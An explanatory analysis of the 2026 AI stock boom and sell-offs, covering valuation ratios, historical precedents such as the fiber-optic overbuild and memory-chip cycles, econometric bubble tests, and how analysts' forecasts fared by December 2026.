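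Klement and Reis adjusted the CAPE for unusually high profits and got 67.6, far above its level in 2000. At the same share prices, that means cutting the profit figure by 39%, even though the figure is a ten-year average that already smooths out good and bad years. The adjustment makes sense only if much of the past decade's profit growth was temporary, as they assumed.

*Portents Of Doom* raises the figure to 75.7, because paper gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia had inflated the S&P 500's profits by about 12% in the first quarter of 2026. This is a mistake. Removing those gains would change the ratio by less than 1%, since one quarter is only a fortieth of the ten years being averaged.

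The concentration figure is less reliable than it looks because Defend and colleagues pick their AI shares each month by how closely the shares move with an AI theme. Between September and December 2025, the AI share of the S&P 500 fell from 38.2% to 27.7%, while the number of companies rose from 44 to 45. The share fell mostly because some very large companies had dropped off the list. Even the lower figure puts more than a quarter of the index's value in 45 companies.

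The 1.9% of GDP figure for AI investment is an average that includes three years of forecasts, and it counts all the spending of a few hyperscalers, some of which happens outside the United States. Railroad investment reached 2.3% from 1865 to 1890, so AI investment would be large by historical standards but not unprecedented.

### The fiber-optic overbuild

The laying of fiber-optic cable is the part of the internet boom that most resembles the building of data centers. In both cases, companies spent huge sums on equipment before they knew what customers would pay to use it.

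Telecom companies laid cable partly because they believed a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would grow almost 13-fold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light down one fiber, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. Even with traffic growing eightfold in three years, much of the fiber sat unused, the price of bandwidth collapsed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Rapid growth in AI use won't necessarily save the builders of data centers either, especially if cheaper models let each data center handle far more work than planned.

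The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, offers an explanation of why sensible companies overbuild. Its 2026 annual report, which *Portents Of Doom* quotes, treats the AI boom as a contest in which each company believes only a few will end up with the market. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In the standard version of this model, each spends $16 billion, for a total of $80 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $60 billion, they lose $20 billion between them, even though each spent a sensible amount for the market it expected.

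Morningstar points out that the fiber crash destroyed $5 trillion of market value but left behind the wiring on which the internet grew. An AI bust would leave less behind, because fiber lasts for decades, while AI chips may earn money for six years or less. On the other hand, AI computing was scarce in 2026, whereas much of the fiber had never been used. This scarcity is good evidence that the early data centers weren't a waste, but weaker evidence about the ones still under construction. The Bank for International Settlements warned that shortages can cause overinvestment, because companies that fear missing out sign long contracts for more capacity.

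### Memory shares peak before memory profits

Dot-com investors paid high prices for companies with little or no profit, whereas memory-chip stocks in 2026 were cheap relative to the companies' enormous profits. On June 20, after Sandisk's shares had risen 4,490% in 12 months, 金融界 listed them at about 14 times expected profit, compared with 21.5 times for the S&P 500. Essaye and others on Wall Street took such low ratios as a sign that investors doubted the profits would last.

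In earlier cycles, shares in memory-chip makers peaked before their sales or profits did. Micron's shares peaked in late May 2018, but its quarterly sales kept rising to a record $8.4 billion in the three months to August. By the end of December the shares had lost about half their value, and a year after the record quarter its quarterly sales were down more than 40%. SK Hynix's shares also peaked that May, although its operating profit didn't peak until the third quarter. In the next cycle, Micron's shares peaked in January 2022 and its sales a few months later.

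This happens because a share price depends on all future profits, while a quarterly report covers three months. The invented chip company from the June example was worth $6,000 without a shortage, and each further year of shortage added $1,000. If investors expect five more years, they will pay $11,000. If chip prices then rise again, so that the shortage adds $1,200 a year, but investors now expect it to last only three more years, the company is worth $9,600. Its shares have fallen 13% even though its profit has risen.

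July 2026 looked very much like this. Samsung and SK Hynix both announced record profits, but their shares fell because investors were arguing about what would happen in 2027 and 2028. By this explanation, memory shares could lose half their value even if nobody had been irrational in June, though there could still have been a bubble on top of the cycle. The fall was also unusually fast. Sandisk lost half its value in four weeks, while Micron took seven months to fall that far in 2018.

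This cycle could still last longer than earlier ones. Vontobel's *Reality check for artificial intelligence* reports that suppliers including SK Hynix expected shortages to last until at least 2029 or 2030. The memory precedent also applies to only part of the AI trade, and is little help in judging companies such as SpaceX, whose shares were expensive by any measure of current profit.

### How economists test for a bubble

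Economists often divide a share price into its fundamental value, which is what the company's future profits are worth today, and a bubble, which is any amount above that. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews the theory, in which a bubble has to keep growing because investors who knowingly hold one want the same return as on other investments.

Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100 and sells for $150, so the bubble is $50. Investors want 10% a year and think there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble will vanish. To make up for that risk, the bubble must grow by 37.5% in any year it survives (1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375). If the fundamental value grows by 5% a year, the share price rises by 15.8% in the first year, 17.9% in the second and 20% in the third. The gains accelerate because the bubble grows faster than the fundamental value and so makes up more of the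 price each year.

The best-known test, which Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in 2015, looks for this acceleration. It uses the logarithm of the price, p, and estimates this equation:

change in p = a + b × (previous p) + effects of recent changes + random error

If b is zero, the price follows a random walk, and its current level doesn't help predict whether it will rise or fall next. If b is negative, the price tends to return to its usual range. If b is positive, a higher price leads to faster growth, which economists call explosive behavior. A share that gains a steady 20% every year isn't explosive, because the logarithm of its price rises in a straight line.

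Researchers estimate b for every stretch of the data above a minimum length and keep the strongest result. They then run the same search on thousands of simulated random walks. If the real price gives a stronger result than 95% of the simulations, they conclude it was explosive. To date the episode, they repeat the search for each day, using only stretches that end on that day. The episode starts when the result first crosses the threshold and ends when it drops back below.

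The test can't distinguish a bubble from a real improvement in profits, because expected profits can accelerate too. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a stock market with no bubble, in which a new technology first raised dividend growth and then faded. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% falsely detected a bubble in 93% of the simulations using share prices, and in 100% using the ratio of prices to dividends. The test also doesn't estimate how far a price is from its fundamental value.

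### What the tests find for AI stocks

| Paper | Data | Result for the AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues (2025) | January 2017 to January 2025 | Bubbles in the Nasdaq and six of the seven largest technology companies from December 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 1975 to December 2025 | No bubble in the Nasdaq |
| Sarkar and Wells (2026) | 2018 to early 2026 | None in the Nasdaq, but bubbles still under way in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron |

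Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the Phillips, Shi and Yu test and found bubbles in nearly all the data they tested. Chen and colleagues applied the same test to half a century of Nasdaq data and found explosive growth only from November 1999 to March 2000. The two papers cover different periods and prepare the data differently, which apparently explains their opposite results.

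Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of technology. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology from 2006 to 2019, and used that relationship to calculate a fair price for 2020 to 2025. The Nasdaq was about 17% below the fair price on average, and they found no sign of a bubble in the difference between the two. When they did something similar for individual companies, the apparent bubble in Nvidia disappeared but the one in Tesla remained.

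This method has a serious problem when applied to the AI boom. Chen and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in investment in information technology raises the fair price of the Nasdaq by about 23%, so if companies are spending too much on data centers, the overspending makes share prices look more reasonable. They acknowledge that a boom can feed back into their measures in this way, and say that finding no bubble therefore doesn't prove there isn't one. For the dot-com years, they still found explosive growth after the adjustment, though only at a lenient threshold and not in every version of the test.

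*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) addressed a different source of false alarms. Share prices swing more widely at some times than at others, and an older version of the test can mistake wide swings for explosive growth. That version flagged 11 of the paper's 12 technology and chip companies for 2022 to 2026, while Sarkar and Wells's version, which allows for changing volatility, flagged six. The evidence was strongest for Micron, with a bubble that began in October 2025 and was still growing when they finished the paper in May.

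The July sell-off was a rough check on those results. Micron lost more than a third of its value, while Alphabet and TSMC held up far better. One hit out of three is a weak record, and anyone who had sold Micron when the bubble supposedly began would have missed most of its rise.

The dates are unreliable in other ways too. Sarkar and Wells put the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble in April 1995, more than four years before the date Chen and colleagues found. Sarkar and Wells also date the collapse of a bubble in Nvidia to September 2024, but "collapse" in these tests means only that growth stopped accelerating. By their own figures, the shares reached $147 two months later, up from about $18 at the start of 2023.

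Defend and colleagues found that AI shares in the S&P 500 gained 267% from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 255% for technology, media and telecom shares from 1997 to 1999. But the AI gains shrank each year, from 88% to 56% to 26%, while most of the dot-com gains came in the last two years. They concluded that AI shares lacked the explosive dynamics of a late-stage bubble, but their data end in March 2026, just before the record quarter for chip shares. By July 19, Steve Sosnick was calling the moves in chip shares "parabolic" and saying that such moves tend to end badly, according to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026).

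### Are bubbles only visible afterward?

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, doubts that tests for bubbles can work. Every test compares the price with some model of what the price should be, such as Chen and colleagues' fair price. If the two differ, either the market or the model may be wrong, and the test can't show which. Fama also objects that people identify bubbles in hindsight. Somebody is always warning that shares are too expensive, and after a crash people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

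A boom followed by a crash isn't necessarily a bubble. *The AI boom*, a post by economists at the European Central Bank (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), explains how investors could behave sensibly throughout. Uncertainty about a new technology makes its shares more valuable, because the best outcomes are so much larger than the worst. A profit of $1 that grows 15% a year becomes about $4 in ten years. If the profit is equally likely to grow 30% a year or not at all, the average outcome is more than $7, although the average growth rate is still 15%.

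As the technology spreads, its failure would hurt the whole economy, and investors can no longer protect themselves by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return. If that return rises from 8% to 10%, a steady stream of profit loses 20% of its value, so shares can fall 12% even if expected profits rise by 10%. Andersson and colleagues concluded that a correction in AI shares was likely whether or not prices were rational, but that its timing could not be known and the pattern was "only identifiable with hindsight".

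Wang and Chen cite the best reply to Fama, a 2019 study by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, which partly supports his argument. The study covered US industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years. About half of these industries lost 40% or more within the next two years, a far higher rate than usual, so a steep rise does signal a higher risk of a crash. But average returns after such rises weren't unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept going up.

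## Had the bubble burst?

Greenwood, Shleifer and You counted a fall of at least 40% as a crash, and by that standard chip shares had crashed by late November 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed at 8,408.59 on November 20, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). That was 42.5% below its June record, whereas July's fall had stopped at about 29%. But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both set new records between the two falls, and investors were still putting very large sums into AI in November. Most people who said in July that the bubble had burst were therefore early, and whether they were right depends on which shares they meant and how they defined "burst".

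### Three meanings of "burst"

Some people call any large fall in prices, usually 20% or more, a burst bubble. This test is easy to apply but proves little, because chip shares had fallen that far about once every 20 months over the previous decade.

Others mean that prices fall and don't return to their old peak. This fits the idea of a bubble better, since a price that people paid only because they expected to sell for more shouldn't recover quickly. But this definition can take years to apply. The Nasdaq took 15 years to pass its 2000 peak, so a few months without a new record aren't enough to show that a bubble has burst.

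"Burst" can also mean that investors and lenders stop paying for data centers, and construction collapses. The Bank for International Settlements, quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, warned that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment.

Suppose a chipmaker's shares fall from $100 to $60, its customers keep ordering, and three years later the shares are at $95. The bubble burst if the definition requires only a 20% fall, or a failure to return to $100 within three years, but not if it requires funding to collapse.

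### People who thought it had burst, or soon would

On July 28, Nick Beams wrote on the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, that the bubble was "starting to rapidly deflate". He argued that the AI business model assumes a few US companies will stay ahead and earn monopoly profits, and that cheap Chinese models threaten this. He also thought Nvidia's planned guarantee for OpenAI raised questions about how much of the boom was circular. His evidence that the bubble had started to deflate was the fall in share prices. A socialist site can be expected to predict a crisis in most years, as can Schiff, who also thought the bubble had probably burst.

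Rapley, writing for the British site UnHerd, had said that if SpaceX's shares kept rising after their debut, AI might be entering its next phase, and that a fall might signal the moment the bubble burst. By July 13 the shares had dropped more than 25%. Rapley also pointed out that most of the Magnificent Seven had peaked around the end of May and had declined since, which fits the meaning of "burst" as a failure to recover. He deserves some credit for naming a test in advance, although SpaceX was a poor one, and he never quite said that the bubble had burst.

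Sell-offs as violent as Korea's in June had previously happened only in bear markets such as the dot-com crash and the Asian financial crisis, according to *The stock market is about to suffer a 'snapback'* (Ma, 2026). Capital Economics took this as evidence of "excessive froth" and doubted that the rally could last.

*Portents Of Doom* said on July 14 that the bubble was about to deflate, and its main concern was funding. It quotes an article called *The Second Derivative*, which argues as follows:

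- OpenAI has promised to pay for far more computing than its business can cover, so it has to pay with investors' money.
- Investors will keep supplying that money only if each funding round values the company above the last.
- OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in early 2024 to $157 billion, $300 billion, $500 billion and then $852 billion, or by 67% to 91% each time. Its planned share offering implied a rise of only about 23%, and OpenAI postponed it.

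The same article estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic owe about half of the $2.1 trillion in signed contracts at the four big cloud platforms. If either company couldn't raise money, the platforms would lose a large part of the future revenue they are building for.

The dependence on two customers is a serious risk, but the slowdown in OpenAI's valuation is weak evidence that the money was running out. The increases had to get smaller eventually, even if nothing was wrong, because four more rises of 70% would have valued the company at more than $7 trillion.

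### People who thought it was a correction

Mike Wilson, chief US equity strategist at Morgan Stanley, told Subhani in August that the bank expected the "underlying earnings and AI infrastructure story" to survive. He thought investors would prefer solid companies to stocks that had recently risen, and that they were no longer rewarding AI spending "on faith alone". Subhani agreed that it was too early to say the building boom had ended. Both were judging by profits and spending, so they didn't count a large fall in share prices alone as a burst bubble.

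Many of the analysts Subhani described were gloomier about prices. They expected the rebound of early August to fail and more volatility to follow.

Bank of America had predicted a modest fall before most of the selling began. On June 30 it reaffirmed a year-end target of 7,100 for the S&P 500, about 5% below that week's close. Ma gives three reasons:

- The most expensive shares had jumped, which in the past had often preceded a "snapback" in valuations.
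- Companies were producing less free cash flow relative to their profits than usual, because hyperscalers were spending so much.
- The bank expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates three times in 2026, and shares were more expensive than before any earlier series of increases except the one that began in 1999.

By July 24, Sebastian Raedler, who heads European equity strategy at the bank, was more worried. He said investors were pricing shares as if the future held no risk. Expectations for profit margins and five-year profit growth were at record highs, yet the extra return investors demanded for owning shares was at a 20-year low. 金融界 reports that the bank's base case was a 7% to 8% fall in US shares, and that Raedler recommended health care and consumer staples.

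A third Bank of America strategist, Michael Hartnett, advised clients in mid-July to retreat from risky assets over the summer. He thought the greatest danger was that hyperscalers would cut capital spending and their shares would still not reach new highs. In that case, he expected heavy selling of banks and industrial companies too, Wallstreetcn reports. Hartnett was the only one of the three whose worst case was a collapse in spending.

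JPMorgan was more optimistic. In June it raised its year-end target from 7,600 to 7,800 because of strong profit forecasts. It also described well what would go wrong in July, warning that crowded positions carried a high risk of a "flash crash" and that companies were selling new shares rapidly.

### People who saw no bubble

Over the July 4 weekend, Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research reaffirmed his forecast that the S&P 500 would end the year at 8,250 and rejected the dot-com comparison. He wrote that investors in the late 1990s paid more and more for each dollar of expected profit. He attributed the 2026 rise to growing profits, which he called "FEMO (fabulous earnings momentum)", rather than to FOMO, the fear of missing out.

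He was right about where the gains came from, but that didn't mean the shares were safe. Memory shares have often peaked while profits were still rising.

Many professional investors agreed with Yardeni. In Bank of America's July survey of 181 fund managers, conducted from July 2 to July 9, 48% said AI stocks were not in a bubble. The same percentage thought large-scale AI spending was the most likely cause of a credit crisis. Chip shares were the most crowded trade according to 82%, so many of the managers who saw no bubble must also have held that view.

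### The recovery that left chips behind

The S&P 500 passed its June record within a week of its July 29 low and closed at 7,737 on August 4. The Nasdaq took longer and set its record in October. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) put the index's November 5 close about 12% below that record, which implies a record of about 27,600. The Nasdaq rose about 13% from its July low to its October high.

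Chip shares recovered only partly. The Philadelphia index rose about 12% over August and September but ended September at 12,628.62, still 14% below its record. It then lost 15.4% in October, the month the Nasdaq reached its high, so other technology shares must have been doing well. CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) noted on October 19 that chipmakers' shares were falling while the companies reported record profits.

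| Index | June record | Low in July | Passed its June record? | December 4 | Fall since June record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | about 7,600 | 7,316.15 | Yes, by August 4 | 7,297.07 | 4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | above 27,000 | 24,442.94 | Yes, in October | 24,186.78 | more than 10% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 14,634.72 | about 10,450 | No | 9,362.48 | 36% |
| Kospi | 9,114.55 | 5,593.56 | No | 5,241.55 | 42% |

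All four indexes were below their July lows on December 4. The Nasdaq was only 1% below its low, and the S&P 500 only 0.3%. The Philadelphia index would have to rise 56% to regain its June record, and the Kospi 74%.

### The November sell-off

The worst day was November 5, when the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315 and the Philadelphia chip index fell 12.25%, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) called it a wipeout for stocks tied to building AI data centers. The chip index lost another 10.73% on November 20 and 7.88% on November 24.

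The chip-stock index fell 25.3% over October and November combined. It had last lost more than 10% in each of two consecutive months in 2008, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Earlier cases came in 2000, 2002 and 2004. All but the 2004 case came during the dot-com crash or the financial crisis, so a run like this doesn't always go with a wider collapse. Even after these losses, the index was up 32% for 2026 on December 4.

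In Seoul the Kospi closed at 4,708.54 on November 23, its lowest since January 13 and 48% below the June record, according to Lee (2026), in *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*. The government prepared a fund to support share prices and planned to make it easier for companies to buy back shares. Choi (2026), in *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market*, blamed the fall on doubts about the returns on AI investment. By December 4 the Kospi had risen 11% from that low, despite losing 5.01% that day, according to 김 (2026), in *코스피, 7거래일 만에 상승세 꺾여…5% 급락 마감*.

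### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's initial public offering, two weeks after the Nasdaq's 5.5% drop, is strong evidence that the money for AI had not run out. On November 19 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻.

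The shares gained 17% on their first day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. By November 24 they had fallen to about $80, below the offer price, and by December 4 they had risen to about $120. The valuation is nearly as unreliable as SpaceX's was, because only about 5% of the company's shares were on sale. But Anthropic keeps the $81 billion in cash whatever happens to the share price.

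The offering is good evidence that funding had not collapsed by November 19, but weaker evidence that funding was safe. Anthropic was growing very fast and its operating losses were small, so investors had less reason to refuse it than any other AI developer. According to Fortune's report on its third-quarter results, Anthropic had also promised to spend about $895 billion, and $81 billion covers only 9% of that.

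The weaker companies, which would run out of money first, were in more trouble. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 30% in the first three and a half weeks of October, as Ma reported that month. OpenAI still hadn't gone public. Oracle's shares fell on December 4 to their lowest in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). *Portents Of Doom* estimated in July that OpenAI alone accounted for roughly $300 billion of Oracle's signed contracts, so the value of Oracle's shares depends partly on whether OpenAI can pay.

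Anthropic's offering may also have drawn money out of other AI stocks, as Rapley had suggested SpaceX's did. The chip index fell 10.73% the day after Anthropic's debut. Shares in Seoul opened sharply lower that morning because the debut hadn't eased worries about heavy AI investment, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares open sharply lower tracking US losses after Anthropic debut* (2026). The amount of money involved makes Rapley's explanation doubtful, though, because the following Monday Nvidia alone gained nearly $1 trillion in market value, about 12 times what Anthropic had raised.

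### Which forecasts could have been wrong?

A forecast can be proved wrong only if it includes a measurable outcome and a date. The three S&P 500 targets include both, and so does the fund managers' view of capital spending.

| Forecast | What it said | On December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | S&P 500 at 7,100 at the end of 2026 | Would need a fall of 2.7% |
| JPMorgan | 7,800 | Would need a gain of 6.9% |
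| Yardeni | 8,250 | Would need a gain of 13.1% |
| 61% of fund managers surveyed in July | No cut in hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 | Right up to the end of October |

Bank of America's forecast was the closest. The S&P 500 seems to have dipped to about 7,003 in late November, below the bank's target, going by the prices shown with Ehsan (2026), *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*. Two of the bank's reasons also held up reasonably well. Hyperscalers' free cash flow shrank, and by December 4 investors saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week. JPMorgan had assumed the Fed wouldn't raise rates until 2027.

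But the target was only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change. The S&P 500 was at roughly 7,470 when the forecast appeared and 2.4% lower on December 4, so about half of the predicted fall had happened. Bank of America also employed several forecasters with different views, so at least one was likely to look right afterward. Raedler expected a larger fall, Hartnett was gloomier still, and the chip analyst Arya was telling clients that Micron deserved a higher valuation.

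Raedler forecast a fall of 7% to 8%, which would have taken the S&P 500 from about 7,430 in late July to between 6,840 and 6,910. In late November, the index was about 6% below its late-July level, which is close to the forecast. Because Raedler gave no date, the forecast could still come true later.

Beams gave neither a size nor a date for the decline. The chip index rose about 15% in the two months after his article, then dropped, and on December 4 it was about 15% below its level when he wrote. He can reasonably claim to have been right about chip shares. But the Nasdaq rose to a record first, so he was at least three months early on the wider market, and AI spending hadn't fallen at all.

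Wilson's verdict was just as vague, and it has held up as stated. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to late October was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and the company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter. Hyperscalers were still planning to spend more in 2027. But anyone who bought chip shares in August because of Wilson's verdict lost money, so the "AI infrastructure story" has to be judged separately from the shares of the companies that supply the infrastructure.

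Hartnett listed four things that optimistic investors were counting on: no hard landing for the economy, no rate increase, no cut in AI spending and no Democratic sweep of Congress. The Democrats then won both houses in November, and a rate increase looked nearly certain by December. The economy hadn't had a hard landing, although US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Hartnett most feared a cut in AI spending. None came, but chip shares still lost more than they had in July.

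### Did the autumn fall have the same causes?

The pattern of losses suggests that the bubble mostly hadn't burst in July. Memory shares fell the most that month, while Nvidia was slightly up for the month when the chip index entered a bear market. In November, Nvidia fell 25%, its worst month since April 2022, and Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centers, fell 26%. If investors had been worried only about the memory shortage ending, as many were in July, both should have held up much better. Broadcom lost less than 1%, so investors weren't selling every AI chipmaker.

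Several of the events blamed for the later falls had no counterpart in July. In late October, bad news from Intel about the personal computer market wiped $1 trillion off chip shares in a day, according to *Intel's woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* (Tom's Hardware). On November 5, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centers, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026). By November 17 they also faced new US controls on remote access to advanced AI chips, according to *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months* (Lee, 2026). Such controls could reduce the number of foreign customers who rent computing from American data centers.

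Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive around November 12, and the company reinstated him on November 23, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, and the Philadelphia index rose about 14%. The next day the index lost nearly two thirds of that gain.

Nvidia's shares can't account for most of the 14%. Nvidia made up about 6% of a large fund of similar chip stocks, so a 31% rise in its shares would add only about 2 percentage points. Investors evidently took Huang's return as good news for the whole industry, though it didn't change what AI was earning for its users. Such large moves in both directions suggest that anxiety drove much of the selling in November.

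Interest rates and oil had deepened the wider market's losses on July 17 and July 29. On December 4, oil prices and Treasury yields both fell, which normally helps shares, but the Nasdaq still dropped 2.37%. Only six of the 11 S&P 500 sectors declined, and technology fell more than 3.8%. This was a sell-off in AI shares, and the rest of the economy contributed little to it.

Both falls involved doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. In July these doubts rested mostly on guesses, such as how Kimi K3 might affect demand. By December investors knew that OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $50 billion, was nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (Park, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been planning to spend around $750 billion on computing power. That equals about 15 years of revenue at the December rate.

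Besides OpenAI's shortfall, December 4 brought bad news about Nvidia. Its shares fell 7.81% after a report that it would miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and it said it expected to file by December 9. The late filing may mean very little. OpenAI's revenue matters more because it bears directly on whether users will pay for the data centers, though the figure covers only one company over two months.
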